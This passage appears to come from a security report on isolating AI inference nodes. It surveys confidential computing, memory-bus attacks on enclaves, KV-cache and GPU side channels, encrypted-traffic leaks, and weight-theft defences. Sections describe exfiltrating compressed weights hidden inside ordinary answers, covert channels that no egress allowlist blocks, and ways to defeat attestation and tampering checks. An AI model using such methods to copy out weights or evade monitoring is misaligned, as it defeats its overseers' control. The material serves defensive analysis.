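The most complete public example of a node closed to its operator is Apple's Private Cloud Compute. It handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. The original version uses Apple's own chips and not Intel's or AMD's enclaves, and it protects the whole server instead of one virtual machine on it. Apple set five requirements:

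- Stateless computation. A node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it after the reply, including in logs.
- Enforceable guarantees. Technical mechanisms back every promise, and none of them relies on outside equipment such as a load balancer.
- No privileged runtime access. Staff have no interface that bypasses the protections, even during a serious outage.
- Non-targetability. An attacker can't go after one chosen person without a broad attack on the whole system.
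- Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers can check the promises, and can check that the software they inspected is the software in use.

The user's device asks for available nodes, and a load balancer returns a small selection. For each one, the device checks a certificate for the node's key and a signed measurement of its software, which must match a release in a public log. The device then encrypts the user's request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address and passes the encrypted request to the load balancer, which forwards it without being able to read it.

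On the node, a process with its own separate memory first handles the request, and then the model computes the answer. The node sends the answer back and deletes the request data. In case the deletion misses something, Apple designed the node to periodically discard and replace the memory areas that handle user data. At every restart, a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, also creates a new random key for the data disk and discards the old one, which makes any data left on the disk unreadable.

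The node has no remote shell, interactive debugger or general-purpose logging, and staff can't switch it into a developer mode. Only logs and metrics that Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave it. Administrators can't add the missing tools, because the node runs only code that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add code while it is running. This presumably makes some faults much harder to diagnose, since engineers see only the measurements chosen in advance.

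### How target diffusion works

Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might still break into a node and read what it is processing, so it tries to make such a break-in expensive. Staff take high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and check the machines again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The design also uses what Apple calls target diffusion to limit what a successful attacker gains.

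Each device encrypts its request to only a few nodes. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes and each device encrypts its request to 30 of them, picked at random. An attacker who controls one node can then decrypt at most about 0.3% of requests (30 ÷ 10,000). In an ordinary cloud service, by contrast, every application server may hold the password to the full customer database, so one break-in can expose every customer's data.

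With c compromised nodes, the share of requests that at least one of them can decrypt is about 1 − (1 − c/10,000)³⁰. That is 3% for 10 nodes and 26% for 100, so the protection depends on someone noticing a large attack. These shares are upper limits, because a node normally receives only the requests the load balancer sends to it.

The load balancer is the weak point in this arithmetic, because attackers who controlled it could put their node in every selection. But the routing information doesn't identify the user, and a single-use credential proves that the request is valid without showing who sent it. The attackers would therefore have to skew the selections for everybody, and Apple designed the selection so that auditors could detect this statistically.

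Diffusion protects a specific person on a given day better than it protects a heavy user over a year. In the same example, someone who sends 1,000 requests has about a 95% chance of having at least one encrypted to the compromised node. The attacker can't choose which request that is, and the routing data doesn't reveal who sent it, but the text of the request may well do so.

### Checking Apple's promises

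Apple publishes the software of every production release so that outsiders can check all this. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple provides, which include a virtual node that runs on a Mac and the source code of certain key components. The company offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a node, and up to $250,000 for access to a user's request data outside the protected boundary.

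Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the public log to publish the software, so a new version can be in use before any outsider has looked at it. Most of what it publishes is compiled code, which is slower to study than source code. Apple also makes the chips, signs the software and writes the code that phones use to check it, so it could probably build a version that read people's requests. But phones would accept that version only if its fingerprint were in the log, which Apple can't quietly edit. The entry would leave evidence for anyone who later took the release apart, which is much more than most cloud customers get.

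In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where it doesn't control the buildings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes nodes there that run Apple's most demanding models on NVIDIA GPUs, with Intel TDX on the processors and Google's Titan security chip. Customers who use TDX usually treat everything outside the virtual machine as hostile and rely on the processor to keep it out. Apple doesn't rely on the processor alone, because someone with privileged access to the host might still learn something through side channels such as timing or memory behaviour.

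Apple counts every layer, from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application, as part of the trusted computing base, and applies the same rules on public inspection and administrator access to all of them. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to back the attestation, so a key stolen from one vendor's chip shouldn't be enough to fake a node. The node's own keys sit in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input.

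Apple announced the design before much of the evidence was available. It said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview and publish more technical detail later in the year. The design is more cautious than a standard confidential virtual machine, but outsiders have had much less time to examine it than the original.

### Attacks on the memory connection

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that showed how much a node's security depends on who can physically access the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

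WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. It extracts the key that signs SGX attestation reports, using second-hand equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory addresses. Intel acknowledges that this can give an attacker unrestricted read and write access to SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at under 50 euros. Both attacks worked on machines with older DDR4 memory.

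The third, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), works on current servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine and signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory connection can recognise repeated values, and sometimes work out a secret from them, without breaking the encryption or knowing the key. Chuang and colleagues explain that the manufacturers gave up a stronger scheme to protect far more memory, raising the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the weakness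 in existing processors with an update.

Losing an attestation key does the most damage because it affects more than the machine the key came from. An attacker with the key can sign a report for software running unprotected on any computer. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. In the law firm's case, the forged report would pass the office server's check, and the server would send the index key to a machine whose owner can read everything.

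Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for a burglar, but not for the operator, who installed the kernel and is the person confidential computing is supposed to keep out.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel responded that its memory encryption is not meant to protect against WireTap or Battering RAM, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It noted that it had described these limits in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the third attack. AMD also said that physical attacks fall outside its threat model, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel offers a stronger integrity mode on recent processors that can help against address manipulation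 like Battering RAM's, but it doesn't claim that this mode stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

The reply accurately describes what the manufacturers promised. But many customers buy the technology so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues found that the gap between what was promised and what customers need is widest in blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with a machine at home as long as it passes attestation.

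For the law firm, the risk depends on who runs the node. Confidential computing still stops a remote administrator with a stolen password, a curious engineer at a console and malware in the hypervisor, because none of them can attach a circuit board to the machine. A technician in a large provider's data centre would need time alone with the right machine to attach one. The owner of a small hosting company could easily arrange that.

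### Proving where a machine stands and who runs it

The firm can't tell from a standard attestation report which of these operators it is dealing with. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains that the report shows that a connection ends in a TEE on a genuine platform but gives no details of the surroundings. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to add those details.

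Rezabek and colleagues combine the usual report on the confidential virtual machine with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or virtual equivalent certified by the cloud provider. Both reports record fingerprints of the same start-up sequence, so a verifier can compare them and detect an attempt to pair a genuine cloud report with a virtual machine running somewhere else. The prototype works with TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's processors don't yet keep the running measurements it needs.

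Other proposals have the machine's owner vouch for it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same idea to several manufacturers' processors. The owner signs each processor's unique number, and the verifier checks that the number in the attestation report matches. If an attacker steals the attestation key from a server in a garage, the key is still tied to that server's number, so the forged report fails. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. One way to register a machine is to have members witness it in person.

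With Sakurai's check, an owner who suspects a break-in can withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. This is more useful than the check's speed. Sakurai argues that it is faster, at about 5 milliseconds against 300 to 550 for a TPM report, but that hardly matters to a firm that checks its node once a morning.

All of these schemes assume that the named organisation guards its machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access, and Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from attacking its own hardware. It is reasonable to trust the company on this basis, but less so to trust every employee, since the experts RAND consulted named insiders as a significant risk.

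Apple can tolerate a few compromised nodes because it has a large fleet and attackers can't tell which node will get a particular user's request. The law firm has one node, so anyone who learns which server it rents knows which one to open. The firm can choose a provider whose buildings and staff it trusts and demand proof that the node is in one of those buildings, or it can buy the server and rely on its own IT staff.

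## What leaks between users who share hardware, and to someone watching the traffic?

Another customer can sometimes learn about the law firm's work by renting space on the same hardware and timing how fast it runs. Someone who can see the firm's network traffic can also learn about the work, even though the traffic is encrypted. Both methods rely on side channels, mainly timing and packet size. Unlike the attacks on enclave memory, which need somebody to open the server, neither requires physical access.

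### Why providers put customers together

To produce each token of an answer, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. One pass through the weights can serve many answers, so an inference server (the software that runs a model for its users) groups requests from different customers into a batch. The GPU's memory then holds those customers' data at the same time. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most private data in such a system is on the GPU, because the CPU only schedules the work, which doesn't require reading the text.

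Part of that data is the KV cache. For every token it reads, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The same opening text always produces the same numbers, so the server can store them and skip the computation when another request begins the same way. Requests often do, because many applications put identical instructions before every question.

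*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how a server finds a match. It cuts the text into blocks of equal length and computes a fingerprint for each one:

h₀ = H(block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j) for every later block,

where H is a hash function. Each fingerprint covers the block and everything before it, so two requests share cached blocks from the beginning up to the first block that differs. The fingerprint depends only on the text and not on who sent it. One customer's request can therefore match text that another customer sent.

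### What a fast reply gives away

A server sends the first token of its answer sooner when the opening of the request is already in its cache. *Mirage* (2026) describes how one customer can use this timing difference to recover a secret from someone else's text. The attacker sends a guess at how the text begins, and a faster first token suggests that the guess is right. The attacker then extends the guess piece by piece.

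Guessing text one block at a time takes far fewer attempts than guessing it all at once. Suppose an attacker knows the law firm's standard contract and wants the client's name, out of 1,000 candidates, and the notice period, out of 20. Guessing both together could take 20,000 attempts, but if they fall in different blocks, guessing one after the other takes at most 1,020. Legal documents are well suited to this attack because much of their wording is predictable. Unpredictable text is much safer, since the attacker has to get a whole block right before the server speeds up.

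The signal is also noisy. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the time difference disappears as a server gets busier, because queueing delays exceed the computing time the cache saves. An attacker would do better on a quiet server, provided the firm's text was still in the cache.

The direct remedy is to include the customer's identity in the fingerprint, so that customers can match only their own text. This takes more memory and computation. Shi and colleagues put the cache of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, at about 400 kilobytes per token. If 100 customers use an application whose instructions run to 2,000 tokens, one shared copy takes 0.8 gigabytes, while 100 separate copies take 80 gigabytes, about the full memory of an H100. The server also has to process the instructions 100 times instead of once. As a compromise, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels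 in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only part of the cache.

The law firm would lose little from full separation. Most of its repeated text is its own contracts, and a second question about the same contract could still use the firm's own cache.

### When the server mixes up its users

A bug in the server can expose users' text directly, while a timing attack yields only guesses that an attacker has to confirm one by one. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some users the chat titles and histories of others, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Inference software is large and changes quickly, so more bugs are likely. Shi and colleagues count 31 published vulnerabilities in vLLM, a popular inference server, and 2.4 million lines of code in PyTorch, a library such servers depend on.

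They also showed what an attacker could do with one of those vulnerabilities, a known flaw in an older version of vLLM. They used it to change the function that looks up which cache blocks belong to which request. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting with their own name, and the server greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, but on the wrong person's data, so a defence that looks for malicious programs would have found nothing.

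In response, Shi and colleagues built GIFT, a system that tracks where each user's data is. They assume that an attacker may control the inference server. GIFT relies on a separate 5,600-line monitor program that has sole control of the GPUs.

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key.
2. The inference server schedules and batches the encrypted requests as usual.
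3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records who owns each region of GPU memory.
4. Before each GPU operation, the monitor applies a prepared rule that states which inputs affect which outputs. It refuses any operation that would combine two users' data, and otherwise records the owner of the result.
5. The monitor encrypts the answer with the owner's key before the inference server receives it.

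An inference server gains nothing by misreporting whose request it is submitting, because the monitor then uses the wrong key and decryption fails.

Earlier tracking systems for GPUs slowed programs down by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1% in tests on NVIDIA A800 cards. It is faster because it tracks whole blocks of memory instead of single bytes, and because the CPU checks the next operation while the GPU is busy with earlier ones. A second version puts the monitor and the GPU in a trusted execution environment, to keep out the operator as well. On an H100, that version's throughput was up to 6.7% lower than an unprotected server's, and up to 10.7% lower with speculative decoding, a technique for producing several tokens at once. Most of the 10.7% comes from the trusted execution environment, since GIFT's throughput was only 2.1% lower than that of a server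 that already used one.

GIFT's main practical limit is its rules. Developers have to help write one for each type of GPU operation, and the current library covers 29 families of operations. If an operation's code isn't available, they have to infer its rule from samples, and the inferred rule may miss a path that data can take. A provider whose server edits prompts would have to move that step into the monitor. GIFT would have prevented Bob from being greeted as Alice, but it does not try to stop side channels, so it does not guarantee protection against an attacker who measures timing.

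### What dividing a GPU separates

Customers who rent GPU capacity, rather than just sending text to a model, can run their own programs on the card. The simplest way to share a card is to have programs take turns, while NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs them side by side. Either way, each program has its own page table, which translates the addresses it uses into locations in the card's memory. A program normally can't read another program's data because no address in its table maps to that data. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) goes further and divides the hardware into slices, one for each customer.

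Page tables are also stored in GPU memory, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to corrupt them using Rowhammer. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which rapid access to one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. The researchers flipped a bit in their own program's page table so that one of its entries pointed to another part of the table. The program could then rewrite its own address translations and reach any memory location on the card.

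Researchers attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card used in workstations and cloud servers, and needed only permission to run ordinary code on it. They extracted secret keys from a cryptography library and weights from a language model. By altering one instruction, they also cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. They then used the card to corrupt NVIDIA's driver on the host computer, which gave them full control of the machine.

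The attack as demonstrated works only when the card's memory error correction is off, although other researchers have defeated error correction on ordinary computer memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such cards with error correction off by default, probably because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by 10%. Large data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory, on which Lin and colleagues knew of no successful Rowhammer attack. They did not know how MIG or confidential computing would affect the attack. NVIDIA learned of the attack in November 2025 and replied that it might update its security notice. For now, a customer renting one of these cards should insist on error correction.

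MIG also has a leak specific to the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a processor and a GPU. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines how the GH200 moves data that the GPU uses often from the processor's memory to the GPU's. Hardware counters track the GPU's accesses, and the driver moves a page of memory once its count reaches a threshold. All MIG slices share these counters, and customers running in containers also share the driver. A customer can therefore time how long its own pages take to move and use that to infer what a neighbour is doing.

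The researchers ran ordinary code in one slice and identified, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models was running in another. When they trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That test used only 20 prompts, and the model handled them one at a time, so token counts would be harder to estimate on a busy server.

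NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue. It argues that the leak is coarse and that untrusted customers don't share an NVLink connection. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is probably right that the stakes are low for the law firm, since a rival gains little from knowing which model the firm uses or how long an answer was. But MIG is supposed to separate customers in hardware, and this leak shows that the separation is incomplete.

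### Separate GPUs in the same server

A firm that rents a whole GPU still shares the server's main memory with users of the other GPUs. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one GPU that repeatedly timed reads from its own area of main memory. The reads slowed when a language model on another GPU was writing to main memory through the same memory controller. The length of the slowdown indicated the length of the model's answer.

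The researchers used three machines with recent NVIDIA workstation and server cards. Their program had no special privileges, and the effect crossed process, container and user account boundaries. On one server, estimated answer lengths correlated with actual lengths at 0.99 when the researchers set the lengths in advance, and at 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could also stop by itself. About a third of the attempts failed because the program couldn't detect where one answer ended and the next began.

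The duration can also show whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are short and its other answers are long. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this worked in two runs out of three, with balanced accuracy of 0.65 and 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. It didn't work at all on Mistral-7B, which tended to answer the forbidden questions in full.

All of this works only if the model writes to main memory steadily, as it may when it is too large for its GPU. Song and colleagues also tested vLLM with a common add-on that moves the KV cache to main memory in short bursts, and their program did no better than chance in four configurations. An operator can nearly eliminate the leak by placing customers on different memory controllers, which cut the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3.

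The same effects can carry deliberate messages. An attacker with one program inside the firm's node and another on neighbouring hardware can have the first create bursts of load, which the second reads as ones and zeros. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second between MIG slices, and Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second between separate GPUs. A page of 3,000 characters would take about three seconds at the higher rate and 20 minutes at the lower one. An egress allowlist can't block such a message because the message never crosses the network. But the attacker has to get code into the node and rent the right neighbouring hardware, so other leaks are more likely for a law firm.

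### What encrypted replies reveal

Even a firm with a whole server has to send answers to its lawyers' laptops. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but not how many there are, because

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

Most assistants stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size and timing of the packets.

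In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much such a recording reveals. They took 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed the recordings with those of 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, leaving 20 phrasings out of training for the test so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising particular questions.

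Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% if the classifier can find every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models, according to the paper's results table, although the number given in its text is 17. It scored 82–84% on Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at a time, and 71–78% on Amazon's Nova models.

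McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic, an observer could catch 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. This projection is fragile. For four of those models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm would cause that drop if the test included about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A test of that size can't show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000, and the researchers advise interpreting the results conservatively. The experiment shows that packet sizes can reveal a conversation's topic, but not that anyone could search a whole country's traffic for it.

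An observer with a particular target, such as one law firm, has an easier job because they have far fewer conversations to sort through and can tolerate some false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or also cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed plausible sentences of an answer from its token lengths.

The researchers tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked less well than on most others:

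| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Fake packets don't slow the answer, but they double or triple the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random text as their fix. The 92.9% figure comes from a test of Microsoft's service with that fix switched on, and McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is then probably no longer practical with current techniques. That may change, since their classifiers kept improving as they collected more recordings.

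### What a dedicated server removes

With no other customers on a dedicated server, the shared-hardware leaks that remain are those inside the firm.

| Leak | What the attacker has to share with the firm | What remains on a dedicated server |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the KV cache | An inference server | Leaks between the firm's own users |
| Mix-ups in the inference server | An inference server | Mix-ups between the firm's own users |
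| Bit flips in GPU memory | A vulnerable GPU, or an operating system that controls one | Attacks by programs inside the node |
| Delays in moving memory pages | A GH200 | Leaks between programs inside the node |
| Delays in main memory | A memory controller | Leaks between programs inside the node |
| Packet sizes and timing | Part of the network path | The whole leak |

Leaks between the firm's own users matter because law firms sometimes have to keep information from passing between teams. If one team advises a buyer and another has advised the seller, neither may see the other's files. With a shared cache, a lawyer on one team could test whether the other team had recently sent a particular clause to the model. The firm can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each client matter, which costs less than keeping one for each of thousands of customers.

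The firm should also deny its assistant's tools access to the GPU. A tool that opens documents and saves drafts doesn't need it, and without it a hijacked tool can't attempt the bit flips that gave Lin and colleagues control of the host.

The network leak may get worse on a dedicated server, because every packet to the firm's node concerns the firm's legal work, while traffic to a large public service comes from many kinds of user. But the firm controls how its node replies, so it can switch off streaming and send each answer in one piece, padded to one of a few standard sizes. An observer would then see when a lawyer asked something and roughly how long the node took to answer. The lawyers would have to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

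## Does isolation protect the model's weights and keep tampered models out?

A model's weights are usually far larger than anything the law firm's assistant sends out. The firm can therefore cap the node's outgoing traffic so that stealing the weights could take years, and its lawyers would never notice the cap. Isolation helps less against a model that somebody tampered with beforehand, because the firm itself brings that model into the node.

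Developers have the most to lose from the theft of model weights. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and usage rules. RAND points to past leaks involving Meta and Mistral.

### RAND's five security levels

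RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption of the weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
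| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, a narrow interface to the weights, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on the output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because a commercial model must be online to serve customers.

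The levels summarise expert opinion. Some experts thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and not burdensome, and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

### What laboratories and standards groups have done since

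When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls to protect the weights, including two-person approval for access and what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic expects to lower the bandwidth limits over time until a thief would probably be caught before copying out all the weights. It also found that setting limits forced its staff to learn what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect and respond to problems.

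The most detailed plan for the top level, SL5, is a draft from March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion.

The proposed design uses an air-gapped network that can span several sites. Systems that work directly with the weights sit inside this network in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one building. Only tested and signed code runs in the enclaves, and hardware limits outgoing data. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft, version 0.1, leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

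Some of the hardware doesn't exist yet either. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a specialised security module for weights. Two years later, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module eighth among the field's priorities. RAND has also outlined ways to oversee developers' security, ranging from government enforcement to self-regulation with government support.

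### How long a capped exit delays a thief

The time to copy a file out is its size divided by the outgoing rate. The table uses one terabyte of weights, the same weights compressed to a sixteenth of their size, and a 40-byte password.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 32 nanoseconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 microseconds |
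| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 40 microseconds |

A cap on outgoing data limits how much an attacker can steal, whatever method they use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. The cap holds even if the attacker controls everything inside the node, as long as a device outside the node enforces it.

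The law firm could set a very low cap. If it has 100 lawyers and each receives ten pages of answers a day, at about 3 kilobytes a page, the total is about 3 megabytes a day. With a cap of 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need 274 years to copy out a terabyte.

This works only if the model is much larger than the answers, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is 16 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half years to steal. If the firm customised a public model by training an adapter, a small file of changes to the weights, the thief could download the public model and steal only the adapter. Stealing a 100-megabyte adapter would take ten days.

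The cap gives almost no protection to small secrets. The password could be sent out at once at any of these rates, and a 50-page contract would use only 1.5% of the firm's daily limit. Developers have the same problem with research ideas. In July 2026, RAND published a separate set of five security levels for research ideas, along with 44 ways to steal them.

### Compression and hidden traffic

Thieves can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. They can compress much further than a company would for everyday use, because they can repair the damage afterwards by retraining the model on their own computers.

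Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an attacker who has taken over a server but has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers to fake accounts. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 10% daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 11.6 days succeeds about 30% of the time. Compressing the weights 16 times raises that to 93%.

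The evidence for such strong compression comes mostly from small models. Brown and colleagues reduced Qwen2-1.5B, an open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold if the original uses the standard 16 bits per parameter.

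They also suggest that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the restored model. Even so, anyone setting a cap on outgoing data should assume that a thief will send much less than the full file.

Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a node that compresses its answers can work under a tighter cap. It also proposes that the most capable models send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which writes the full answer.

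Another defence is to check the model's answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines such checks with a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't send data unprompted. Brown and colleagues favour a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It is cheap and could help a developer prove ownership, but it would do little for a law firm worried about client text, since the mark becomes useful only after the theft.

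### Copying the behaviour instead of the file

A rival can copy much of what a model does without taking the weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The traffic looks like normal use because the answers leave through the usual output channel.

A bandwidth cap gives little protection here. At 10 megabytes a day, someone copying the model would collect a gigabyte in 100 days. That is only 0.1% of a terabyte of weights, but it is enough for more than 300,000 pages of training examples.

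Brown and colleagues note that a distilled copy typically performs well below the original model. Attackers can also try to calculate the original model's weights from its answers, which is called extraction. Researchers have recovered all the weights of a simple classifier this way. They have also recovered the exact final layer of a language model, but that layer is a small part of a large model. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed that nobody could say with much confidence how feasible such attacks were.

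The main remedies are to know who the users are and to limit how much each one can ask, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. This is easier for the law firm than for a public service because only the firm's lawyers have accounts. Someone trying to copy the model would need to be an employee or steal a login, and could probably do more harm by asking it about clients.

### Models that are only partly shielded

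If a vendor installs its own secret model on the law firm's server, the firm's IT staff become the operators the vendor wants to keep out, because they might copy the weights. A confidential GPU would protect the whole model, but many machines don't have one, so some designs put a small part of the work in an enclave on the CPU and leave the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke a common version of this design. The vendor first shuffles the weights so that they are useless without a secret order, which only the enclave holds. The enclave must then use that order without revealing it to the GPU:

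1. It adds random noise m to the intermediate values a, applies the secret order and sends the result to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled weights. The two shuffles cancel out, which gives (a + m)W, where W stands for the original weights.
3. The enclave subtracts mW and is left with aW, the result it wanted.

The difficulty is in step 3. For fresh noise, calculating mW takes as much work as the multiplication that the enclave wanted to hand over. Designers therefore prepare a few noise patterns in advance, ten in these tests, and store the product of each with W. For each request, the enclave mixes the same patterns in new proportions:

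m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α₁₀m₁₀.

The enclave's noise always combines the same patterns, in random proportions. An attacker who controls the GPU can return zeros, so that the enclave's next message contains only noise. Ten of these messages reveal every direction the noise can take, which lets the attacker separate the noise from real data and work out the secret order. The attack failed with fewer than ten messages and always succeeded with ten. Preparing more patterns only delayed the attack proportionally.

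The original paper reports that this attack took 6.2 minutes to recover the secrets of a single layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Forough and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, describe it as recovering the model's weights in about six minutes, but the model has 32 layers. At the original paper's rate, recovering all of them would take a little over three hours, or less if the attacker worked on several layers at once. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took about 101 minutes.

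Three hours is still very little time to steal a model. The copy scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Saini and colleagues also defeated a related tampering check, in which the enclave hides questions with known answers among the real ones. Those questions also came from a fixed set of patterns, so an attacker could learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the answers to the rest.

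The attack works even if the enclave itself has no flaws. It exploits the reuse of secret noise, which a node doesn't need if the whole model is inside a protected processor and GPU. The firm should therefore ask a vendor which parts of the computation happen outside the protected hardware, and what hides the data there.

### Code that arrives with the model

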